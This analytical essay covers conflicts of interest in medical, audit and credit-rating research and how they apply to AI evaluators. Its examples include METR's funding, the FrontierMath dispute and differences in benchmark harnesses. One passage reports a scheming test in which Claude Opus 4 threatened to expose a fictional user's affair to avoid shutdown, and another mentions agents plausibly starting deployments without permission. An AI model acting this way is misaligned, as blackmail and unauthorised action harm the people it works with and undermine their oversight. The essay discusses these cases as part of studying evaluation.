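Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, looked at 206 articles on the health effects of soft drinks, juice and milk. To keep their own expectations from affecting the count, two of them classified each article's conclusion without seeing the authors' names or the funding, and a third classified the sponsors without seeing any conclusions.

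They found the sharpest contrast in interventional studies, in which people (or samples of human tissue) receive the drink and researchers measure the effect. None of the 16 studies funded solely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with 7 of the 19 (37%) without industry funding. These counts, which are small, come from a commentary on the study, *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007).

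Across all types of article, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high with industry funding. The interval around this estimate runs from 1.3 to 46, so the true effect could be modest or very large. Odds ratios also sound larger than the difference they describe. In the interventional studies, 100% of the industry-funded studies and 63% of the others avoided an unfavourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.6.

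Sponsorship may also affect how people summarise existing research. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* covers reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that had no industry sponsor or named no funder. Most reviews in both groups had a high risk-of-bias rating (3 of 4 and 20 of 23), so again the rating didn't separate them. But there were only four sponsored reviews, so one more or one fewer favourable result would change the comparison a lot.

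*A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* found that, in the three clinical nutrition journals it covered, statistically significant main results were more common in studies that reported no funding than in industry-funded ones. This counts against any simple rule that company money produces positive findings. But a significant result isn't always the one a funder wants. A soft drink company, for example, would welcome a trial that found no effect on weight. Some studies that reported no funding may also have had a funder.

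### How an interest reaches the result

According to Medical Xpress, Lundh and colleagues say a sponsor can influence a study through the way researchers frame the question, design and conduct the study, analyse the data, choose what to report, and put a "spin" on the conclusions. Lesser and colleagues add the sponsor's choice of what to fund, and most of these kinds of influence don't require anyone to lie.

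Sponsors can influence research by choosing which questions to fund. In the nutrition study, every article funded solely by industry was about a drink in which the sponsor had a financial interest, either its own or a competitor's. A juice company might pay for research on antioxidants but never on tooth decay. Even if each paper were accurate, people who read all of them would still overestimate how healthy juice is.

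The choice of comparison can also affect a trial's result. A new painkiller will probably look better against a placebo, or against a low dose of an older drug, than against the older drug at full strength. A trial with a weak comparison can still be randomized, blinded and complete, and so get full marks on the standard checklists. This is probably part of why checklist scores don't explain the gap that Lundh and colleagues found.

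Sponsors and researchers can also withhold unfavorable results. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how often published trials left out outcomes, but that check can't detect unpublished trials. By the usual statistical threshold, about one in 40 trials of a useless drug will show a significant benefit by chance. A company that ran 40 trials and published only that one would have credible-looking evidence to show doctors.

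The last stage is interpretation, when researchers decide what their numbers mean. Conflicts of interest can bias it, as in sponsored trials whose conclusions don't match their results and reviews based on selective literature searches.

A sponsor can bias findings through its choice of people. It can fund researchers who already agree with it and invite only friendly speakers to a conference whose papers will appear in a journal. None of them has to change their mind, so checking any one person's honesty won't reveal the bias.

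Lesser and colleagues argue that money differs from researchers' ordinary biases because it pushes in the same direction year after year. They accept that ordinary biases tend to cancel out over time, since one scientist can make a career from a theory and another from debunking it. Miriam Solomon's account of science even relies on biases being well spread. The argument about money seems right wherever the companies in an industry want the same answer, but it is less clear where rivals fund studies of each other's products, as a milk producer might do with soft drinks.

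### Do sponsors simply back better products?

Much of this evidence has an innocent explanation. Companies drop their weakest products before paying for large trials, so the products they do test may be better than average. They can also afford bigger trials, which are more likely to detect a real benefit.

Critics of industry sometimes understate the force of this objection. Suppose sponsored and unsponsored trials test drugs that work equally well. If the unsponsored trials are large enough to detect the benefit 70% of the time and the sponsored ones 90% of the time, then even without bias, sponsored trials will produce favourable results 1.29 times as often, which is about the ratio Cochrane reports.

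Comparing effect sizes would help tell the two explanations apart, because a bigger trial is more likely to detect a benefit but shouldn't, on average, make it look larger. Lundh and colleagues couldn't combine the results of the 19 papers in their review that compared effect sizes, because the data were in such different forms and the results were so mixed.

Some of the other evidence is harder to explain without bias. If sponsored trials had better products, their results and conclusions should both be more favorable, but the two should still match. In sponsored trials, they more often didn't. The sweetener reviews dealt with the same general question, so differences between products are a poor explanation for their disagreement, though there were very few reviews.

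So it's reasonable to believe that sponsorship biases medical research, but we can't tell how much of the 1.27 is bias, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. To find out, someone would have to change who pays and keep everything else the same.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did something similar with pollution audits in Gujarat, a heavily industrialised Indian state.

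Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. For the plants in the study, a private audit firm was supposed to visit in three seasons of the year, measure the pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor. There were safeguards on paper. For instance, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could take away the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

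The researchers worked with the regulator to put about half of 473 plants under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient auditor or fire a strict one. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of a real audit and didn't depend on the findings.

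The researchers also introduced back-checks, in which staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

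Each of these changes would probably have had little effect on its own. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee or passed some of it back to the plant. With back-checks but no random assignment, plants would still have hired their own auditors, so auditors would have had a reason to be known for leniency.

Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges back-check some plants still audited under the old rules, which showed how inaccurate the ordinary audits were. For suspended particles, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. A plant with a reading in that range passes without looking suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings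 falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. But auditors under the new rules still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14% there.

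Plants under the new rules then began to pollute less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

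How the regulator responded to pollution explains this fairly well. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate audits changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

Duflo and colleagues didn't have enough plants to test each part of the package separately. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They also warn that back-checkers might collude with auditors if such a system ran for longer than two years.

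The result may not apply elsewhere. A second visit can show roughly what a pollution reading should have been, but it's harder to check an auditor's judgment of whether a company's plans are adequate. Frequent reassignment is also a bigger drawback where auditors need a long time to learn how a client works, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits. Still, the experiment answers the objection about better products for this market, because it assigned plants to audit rules at random.

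### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Many charge the issuer (the company or institution whose debt they rate), and some charge the investors who use the ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the agency that charged issuers plausibly had more business at stake.

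This is good evidence that fees influenced the ratings, although the fees weren't assigned at random. Both agencies were rating the same companies, so the quality of the companies can't explain the difference. Different methods could explain why the agencies disagreed, but not obviously why they disagreed more when more money was involved.

Duflo and colleagues also describe a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt that banks divide up and sell to investors. Within a single rating agency, the surveillance team judged these more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team did, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades.

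In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront. This made it harder for an issuer to withhold payment for a rating it disliked. The issuer could still hire a different agency next time, a choice that companies in Gujarat lost when their auditors were randomly assigned.

### How honest researchers can be misled

The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner asked how bias in the people who take the money affects everyone else in the field. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (2015), they add one biased agent to Zollman's model of researchers who share their results. The agent never changes its position, whatever the evidence. They conclude that this agent prevents the honest researchers from ever converging on the truth.

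This can happen even when the biased member produces little of the evidence. Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients and drug B cures 50%. Honest researchers treat 900 patients a year with whichever drug looks better, judging each by its overall cure rate across all the results they have heard of. They have tried B on 900 patients, cured 450, and gone back to A. B's manufacturer keeps testing B on 100 patients a year and always reports 70 cures.

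After nine years, B's combined record is 1,080 cures in 1,800 patients, or 60%. A year later B looks better than A, and the honest researchers switch to it. Results from their next 900 patients lower B's cure rate to about 58%, so they return to A and stop collecting evidence on B, while the manufacturer's reports raise the figure again. The researchers will keep switching as long as the manufacturer keeps reporting, and each switch to B gives 900 people a year of worse treatment.

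The weakness is the same as in Zollman's original model. Once the honest researchers stop testing B, the only new evidence about it comes from someone who wants it to win.

Holman and Bruner explore two remedies, one of which lets researchers choose whom to trust. In the example, researchers could notice that the manufacturer reports 70% where they had found 50%, and start to ignore it. A more cautious manufacturer would be harder to catch but would have less influence, since a claim of 62% would take 45 years to bring B level with A. The remedy works best if some honest researchers keep testing B, because otherwise researchers have only old results to compare with the manufacturer's new ones.

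A sponsor can bias a field's findings even when every researcher is trustworthy, so choosing whom to trust doesn't solve the problem. Holman and Bruner describe how this happens in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). Researchers often disagree about methods in good faith, and some methods happen to give results that a sponsor likes. If the sponsor funds the people who already use those methods, they can do more work and publish more. Universities and younger scientists reward productive researchers, so the sponsor's preferred methods spread.

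Suppose 20 laboratories are evenly split between two methods and each publishes two papers a year. A sponsor funds the ten whose method suits it, and each of those now publishes six a year. Three quarters of the field's papers then use the favoured method. If the next generation of laboratories copies methods in proportion to the papers it reads, 15 of the 20 will use that method, and in the generation after that 18 will. Nobody has altered a result or changed their mind for money. Declarations of interest wouldn't reveal much, because the researchers could truthfully say they had used the same method before the sponsor arrived.

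Holman and Bruner use the history of drugs for irregular heartbeat as an example. Some researchers judged these drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, and others by whether patients lived longer. Companies had good reason to fund the first approach, since the drugs did suppress the beats. A large trial eventually showed that some of the drugs increased the risk of death.

Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding could make the problem worse. A public funder that awards grants on merit will tend to pick laboratories with strong publication records, and the sponsor has already influenced which laboratories have them. To avoid this in the example, the public funder would have to deliberately support some of the less productive laboratories.

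## Which conflicts of interest do AI evaluators have?

AI evaluators depend on the companies they assess in more ways than a drug researcher usually depends on a sponsor. A developer controls access to its model, may pay the evaluator, and may have trained some of the evaluator's staff. Much of the evidence about these ties comes from evaluators who chose to disclose them, so they can look worse than evaluators who disclose nothing.

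### Fees and free computing power

The most obvious conflict of interest arises when the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. Anthropic justified paying Accenture directly by the importance and urgency of the work, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to CNBC (2026). Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor has to worry about what happens after an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" A fixed fee doesn't remove that worry, because the company can still hire someone else the next time, as the polluting plants in Gujarat could.

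METR uses the free tokens it gets from developers for "evaluations, research, and engineering". Tokens spent on testing a company's model are part of what the test requires, like the car a manufacturer supplies for a crash test. Tokens spent on METR's other research and engineering raise the greater conflict of interest because they are closer to a gift, and METR would have to find the money elsewhere if the gift stopped. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to have "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

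Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment for its six-week pilot inside OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a temporary workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

### Donors and shareholders

An evaluator that refuses fees needs donors, and wealthy people who care about AI have often invested in AI companies. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. METR can't accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but that rule doesn't cover outside investors.

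Such donors do not necessarily want reassuring results. Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, which probably would not have helped the value of his shares. There is no public evidence that either man has tried to influence METR's findings. The connection still matters because readers who know that METR takes no money from AI companies may assume that none of its money comes from people with a stake in those companies.

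METR's funding has grown quickly. CNBC reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 came to $13.6 million. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since donors may pay commitments over several years. But in its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR was still looking for money for all three of its main lines of work.

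Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks for industry tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in the same month. It had grown from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Its investors will expect a return, and AI developers are among the obvious customers for an evaluator. Evaluators are still much smaller than the companies they assess, and METR, for example, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

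Evaluators' employees can also own shares in the AI companies whose models they evaluate. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that some of the people with the right skills come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time after leaving. An employee in that position could lose money by reporting a serious problem.

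Publicly documented cases among evaluators' own staff are hard to find, but a related case shows why selling shares isn't always simple. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky took leave from running Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and explored working on AI safety standards. His wife is the president and a co-founder of Anthropic. He disclosed that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her shares to charity. She didn't plan to part with all of them, partly because she could use their voting rights to influence the company.

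### Other business with the same client

Accenture and Anthropic have a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to large companies. The evaluators come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, so different people may well do the two jobs. But Accenture as a whole gains when more of its clients buy Claude, and a damaging evaluation could put them off. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. When NPR asked for comment, Accenture pointed to those releases and Anthropic didn't respond.

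Koivula and Tlaie compare this kind of tie to Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Andersen audited Enron's accounts and also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. The comparison illustrates the incentive, although nobody has accused Accenture of hiding anything. An evaluator that does a lot of other business with the company it evaluates could lose that income as well as the evaluation fee, so readers need to know the size of both.

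### Shared careers and friendships

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. She told TIME (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees and thought a neutral outside body should develop evaluations. Her background could have made her more sympathetic to her former colleagues or harder on them. She also knew how such a company works, which an outsider would have taken a long time to learn.

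Evaluators also go to work for developers. Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research and Tomek Korbak at UK AISI before they joined OpenAI. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed both, saying that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. They believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Koivula and Tlaie fear that an evaluator who hopes for a job will go easy on a future employer. Whoever is right about the dismissals, the case suggests that a former evaluator may also be the insider most willing to talk to evaluators.

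Some ties are personal. METR works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and has disclosed that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of such companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. That is probably true in a field this small. An evaluator could still keep employees off projects that involve their spouses or close friends. METR says that under its new policy on conflicts of interest, it weighs the skills it needs against potential bias.

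### The next round of access

Even a nonprofit that refuses money from developers depends on them for access to unreleased models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

METR has described how its wish to preserve working relationships with AI companies affected its *Frontier Risk Report*. Partly for that reason, it let companies withdraw silently from the exercise and set a fairly high bar for challenging the passages they wanted removed. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capability or safety. METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises.

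Careful writers often drop weak claims, so that part of the account isn't damning in itself. But readers can't tell whether METR would have dropped an equally weak claim that made a company look good. Leaving out comparisons between companies is probably worse for readers, because regulators and customers have good reason to want to know which company takes the greater risks.

Transluce's pilot creates a similar incentive on a shorter timescale. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore finish its report on the pilot at about the time it needs OpenAI's agreement on the broader assessment. Transluce has promised to publish which requests OpenAI declined, so it will at least be harder for OpenAI to refuse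 quietly.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-known conflict of interest in AI evaluation involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, announced in November 2024. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch kept nearly all the problems private so that developers couldn't train on them, but it didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for the work.

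On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. The same day, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of the benchmark's paper. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about the funding. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they were unaware that OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

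Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied on LessWrong that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally.

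Epoch then gave more details of the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and Epoch would withhold the solutions to a separate set of 50. Epoch also promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access, and later published a description of OpenAI's role alongside the benchmark.

The held-out problems are the most useful part of the remedy, because they let Epoch check for cheating. If an OpenAI model did much better on problems whose solutions the company had than on equally hard ones whose solutions it didn't have, that would suggest that the solutions were in the model's training data. But a company can benefit from access without breaching the agreement. Its researchers could see which kinds of mathematics the test covers and work on those, while competitors who couldn't see the problems would have to guess.

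Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the model, the amount of computing and the set of problems all differed from those in OpenAI's December test. But the secrecy had given people a reason to suspect the company before anyone could check the score, and it damaged trust in a benchmark that was valuable partly because its problems were private.

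### What the evaluators' own policies cover

Evaluators disagree about which payments create a conflict of interest. METR refuses fees, while Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says evaluators should generally charge a fair market price, as they do in established industries. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome and, apart from the contract for the work, accepts no grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation.

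| Evaluator | Fees | Computing power | Staff shares | Cooling-off period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None from AI companies | Accepts free tokens, including for its own research | No rule in its public summary | No rule in its public summary |
| Transluce, OpenAI pilot | None | OpenAI pays | OpenAI may screen staff for conflicts | None in the published terms |
| Apollo Research | Market rate, whatever the result | No specific rule in its published norms | Anyone with a financial interest sits out | None in its published norms |
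| Accenture, for Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Works inside Anthropic | Not addressed in the announcement | Not addressed in the announcement |

Apollo's position is defensible, because a market-rate fee for a defined job is visible and limited, while an organisation can come to rely on open-ended free tokens without anyone putting a price on them. But a ban on outcome-based pay covers only the current contract. An evaluator that earns most of its income from two or three developers will still find it hard to ignore the hope of another contract.

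FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does some paid work for developers, promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for for-profit developers. Readers can use that fraction to judge directly how much FAR.AI depends on those developers, which a general promise of independence wouldn't let them do. FAR.AI has also turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish.

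The last column of the table, on cooling-off periods, has the fewest entries. A cooling-off period would bar evaluators from joining a company for some months after assessing it, or from assessing a former employer soon after leaving. Requiring shareholders to recuse themselves doesn't address these conflicts, because an evaluator can have a job offer from a company without owning its shares. A cooling-off rule would further limit who can do evaluations in a field that is short of qualified people, but even a small organisation could probably manage a short ban on assessing a recent employer.

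### Do these ties change results?

AI researchers' ties to companies are much easier to show than any effect of those ties on their findings. The largest count, by Bosten and Kleinberg, covers 58,687 papers published between 2000 and 2024 in the main venues for research on language processing, after excluding files with missing or garbled information. They sorted each author's affiliation by searching for words such as "University" or "Corporation" and the names of companies such as Meta and OpenAI. They counted a paper as having a conflict of interest if at least one author had an industry affiliation.

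By that measure, 16,226 papers had at least one industry author. Of these, 1,574 had only industry authors, so about 90% were collaborations between companies and other institutions. The share of papers with an industry author stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was higher at the most prestigious conferences. At EMNLP, one of the two leading conferences, 35% of papers had an industry author, compared with 18% at workshops.

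This method misses many conflicts, because a university researcher who receives grants, free computing or consulting fees from a company counts as having no conflict if the paper lists only the university. Company researchers who publish under their employer's name do count, although their readers are unlikely to be misled. Bosten and Kleinberg also covered all language-processing research, not only evaluation, and the conferences they studied didn't require authors to declare their interests. They recommend that authors do so with a simple statement or checkbox when they submit a paper.

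Undeclared interests also appear in writing about policy. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article on AI policy had undisclosed company affiliations. One was a vice president at Meta, and the other four had co-founded companies. The article's authors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they didn't name the companies.

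No published study appears to have shown that ties like these change the results of AI evaluations. The evidence from medicine and auditing makes an effect plausible, and METR's account of its own editing shows one way it could happen, but neither is enough to estimate its size. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company. For evaluators, a better test would be to give several organisations with different ties the same model and the same amount of time, or to assign evaluators to developers at random. It would be hard to collect enough cases, because there are so few evaluators and developers are free to decline.

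### Incentives to find danger

Evaluators can also gain from bad news about AI. METR tells prospective donors that people could lose control of AI systems and that the world needs early warnings. If its tests kept finding that models were harmless, some donors would presumably give their money to other causes. METR's big fundraising success came during a year of alarming incidents, though METR had also been expanding its work.

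This criticism became prominent in 2025, after UK AISI published a report on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people using it. The report said that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and led researchers to exaggerate their conclusions. It compared them with 1970s studies in which researchers eager to talk with apes read too much into chimpanzees' signs. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the tests used a flawed method "effectively designed to grab headlines".

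His main example was an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the team had deliberately closed off the models' other options. When a model tried to email the chief executive, they added a line saying he was on a plane. Lynch defended this as a way to educate people about the risks by making the demonstration as shocking as possible. Other researchers argue that extreme cases show what a model can do under particular conditions, even if they don't prove that it will do the same in ordinary use.

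That defence is sound for a claim about what a model *can* do, as long as the researchers describe the set-up prominently. It doesn't support a claim about how often models blackmail people, which is what many readers took the headlines to mean. The case also fits poorly with the theory that outside evaluators exaggerate danger to please their donors, because the study came from a developer. Much of the sharpest criticism came from a government evaluator, which suggests that the field can correct this kind of error.

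Evaluators do publish reassuring results, such as METR's lower revised time horizon for GPT-5.4. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and called this "really good news". Others try to limit the incentive by staying out of politics. Epoch AI tells donors in *Support Us* that it takes no position on AI policy and doesn't lobby.

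Pressure from developers and pressure from worried donors may not cancel out, because they can affect different parts of the same report. Developers care most about how their own company compares with its rivals, while donors who fear a catastrophe care about the overall level of danger. An evaluator could satisfy both by warning about the industry in general and avoiding criticism of any particular company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* somewhat fits this pattern. It concludes that AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started small deployments without permission, though not highly robust ones, and it avoids drawing attention to which company's agents were the most worrying. The evidence may well justify that conclusion, but it gives little help to a reader who wants to choose between the companies.

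## How much does an outside measurement add to the developer's own?

Even an honest outside result can add a lot or very little to what the developer has already published, depending mostly on how the developer chose which result to publish and how similar the outside evaluator's method is to the developer's.

### A pass chosen from three runs

Suppose a reader thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and the developer has a test that safe models pass 95% of the time and unsafe models pass 30% of the time. The developer promises to run the test once and publish the result, and the model passes. Among 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, 95 of the safe and 30 of the unsafe would pass, so the reader's confidence that this model is safe should rise from 50% to 95/125, or 76%.

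Now suppose the developer runs the test three times and publishes only the best result. If the runs are independent, an unsafe model fails all three 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). About 66 of the 100 unsafe models would therefore have a pass to publish, as would nearly all the safe ones. The same announcement should then raise the reader's confidence only to 60%.

An outside evaluator then runs the test once, having promised to publish the result either way, and the model passes. The reader's confidence should rise from 60% to 83%. Two passes from single, pre-announced runs would have justified 91%. Failure on the outside test would have changed the reader's confidence more, cutting it from 60% to about 10%.

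All this assumes that the reader knows about the extra runs. A reader who doesn't will be too confident after the developer's announcement and still too confident after the outsider's. If the developer publishes only its best run, the reader can't tell whether the model passed one, two or all three runs. Publishing all three results would fix this. Three passes would justify 97% confidence. Two would justify 42%, which is less than the reader started with, because safe models rarely fail. One would justify less than 2%.

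Developers do publish maximums. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the model in September 2026, says its scores are "the maximum at any effort", where effort is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. Customers can choose the best setting too, but the highest score also tends to be one that was raised by chance. If six settings were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of the six would be almost 4 points too high on average.

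Outside evaluators sometimes select results in the same way. The Terminal-Bench benchmark tests models on tasks they carry out by typing commands into a computer. The leaderboard on Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page lists each model version only with the agent software that gave it the best result.

### Repeating the test or changing it

Averaging several evaluators' scores cancels out their errors only if the errors differ. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the error in each evaluator's score, *n* the number of evaluators, and *r* the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. To find the variance of the average, add up *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², then divide by *n*²:

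Variance of the mean = *s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

If four evaluators' scores each have a standard error of 4 points and their errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), the average of the scores has a variance of 4, so its standard error is 2.0 points. If *r* is 0.5, the variance is 10 and the standard error is 3.2 points. A correlation of 0.5 would arise if half the error variance in each score came from something the evaluators all share, such as a harness or a faulty answer key. At that correlation, the three extra evaluators reduce the standard error by about a fifth, compared with half if the errors were unrelated.

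Hiring more evaluators with correlated errors won't help much. As *n* grows, the variance of their average approaches *rs*², so in this example the standard error never falls below 2.8 points. Two evaluators with uncorrelated errors would be enough to reach that level.

This is why using a different method can add more than repeating the same one. Suppose a fifth evaluator joins the four whose errors are correlated. If she repeats their method, the standard error falls from 3.2 to 3.1 points. If she uses a method whose errors are unrelated to theirs, and readers weight her score correctly, it falls to 2.5. Even a cruder method with unrelated errors, off by 6 points instead of 4, lowers it to 2.8. So once several groups have run the same benchmark, a funder will probably learn more by paying for new tasks or expert red teaming than for another run.

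Shared errors matter less when the aim is to compare two models. If a harness lowers both scores by 5 points, the difference between them stays the same. When each score has a standard error of *s* and the errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the difference is 2*s*²(1 − *r*). If *s* is 4 points, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points when the errors are uncorrelated and 4.0 when *r* is 0.5.

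Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the order of the 19 agents they tested. A shared fault leaves the ranking roughly right only if it affects all the models about equally, and a harness may suit one company's models much better than another's.

### Why developers' and outsiders' scores differ

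The best-known gap is still the difference of about 15 points between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3 on FrontierMath. Several things had changed between the two tests, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Customers could learn from Epoch's result roughly what to expect from the product they could buy, but nobody could use it to establish whether OpenAI's claim about the earlier model was accurate.

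Scores can mislead people just because the tested model differs from the released one. In the same month as Epoch's test, Meta admitted to promoting scores from a different version of a model than the one it gave developers, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*.

In September 2026 ARC Prize isolated the effect of the harness on a model's score. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that uses OpenAI's features for managing a long conversation. The higher score also cost less to produce, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

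OpenAI had already explained the reason in July, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its staff examined the model's attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once this record passed 175,000 characters, the harness began deleting the oldest part. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the staff kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of losing it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

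The UK AI Security Institute warns that evaluators can overestimate a model if they tune their methods, such as the harness, on the same tasks they use for scoring. It keeps the tuning and scoring tasks separate. OpenAI reported its gain on public games, while ARC Prize tested Astra on games that aren't openly available, so tuning to particular games is unlikely to explain the 99.9%.

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the harness with OpenAI's features, well above its best score in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra oddly scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), which a single run at one setting would not have shown.

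ARC Prize defends its standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. OpenAI replies that people who use its products have both settings switched on. Both are right, since 99.9% is the better measure of what Astra can do and 62.7% is the better starting point for comparing it with another model. ARC Prize will now publish both kinds of score, a change it made after OpenAI pointed out a weakness in its practice.

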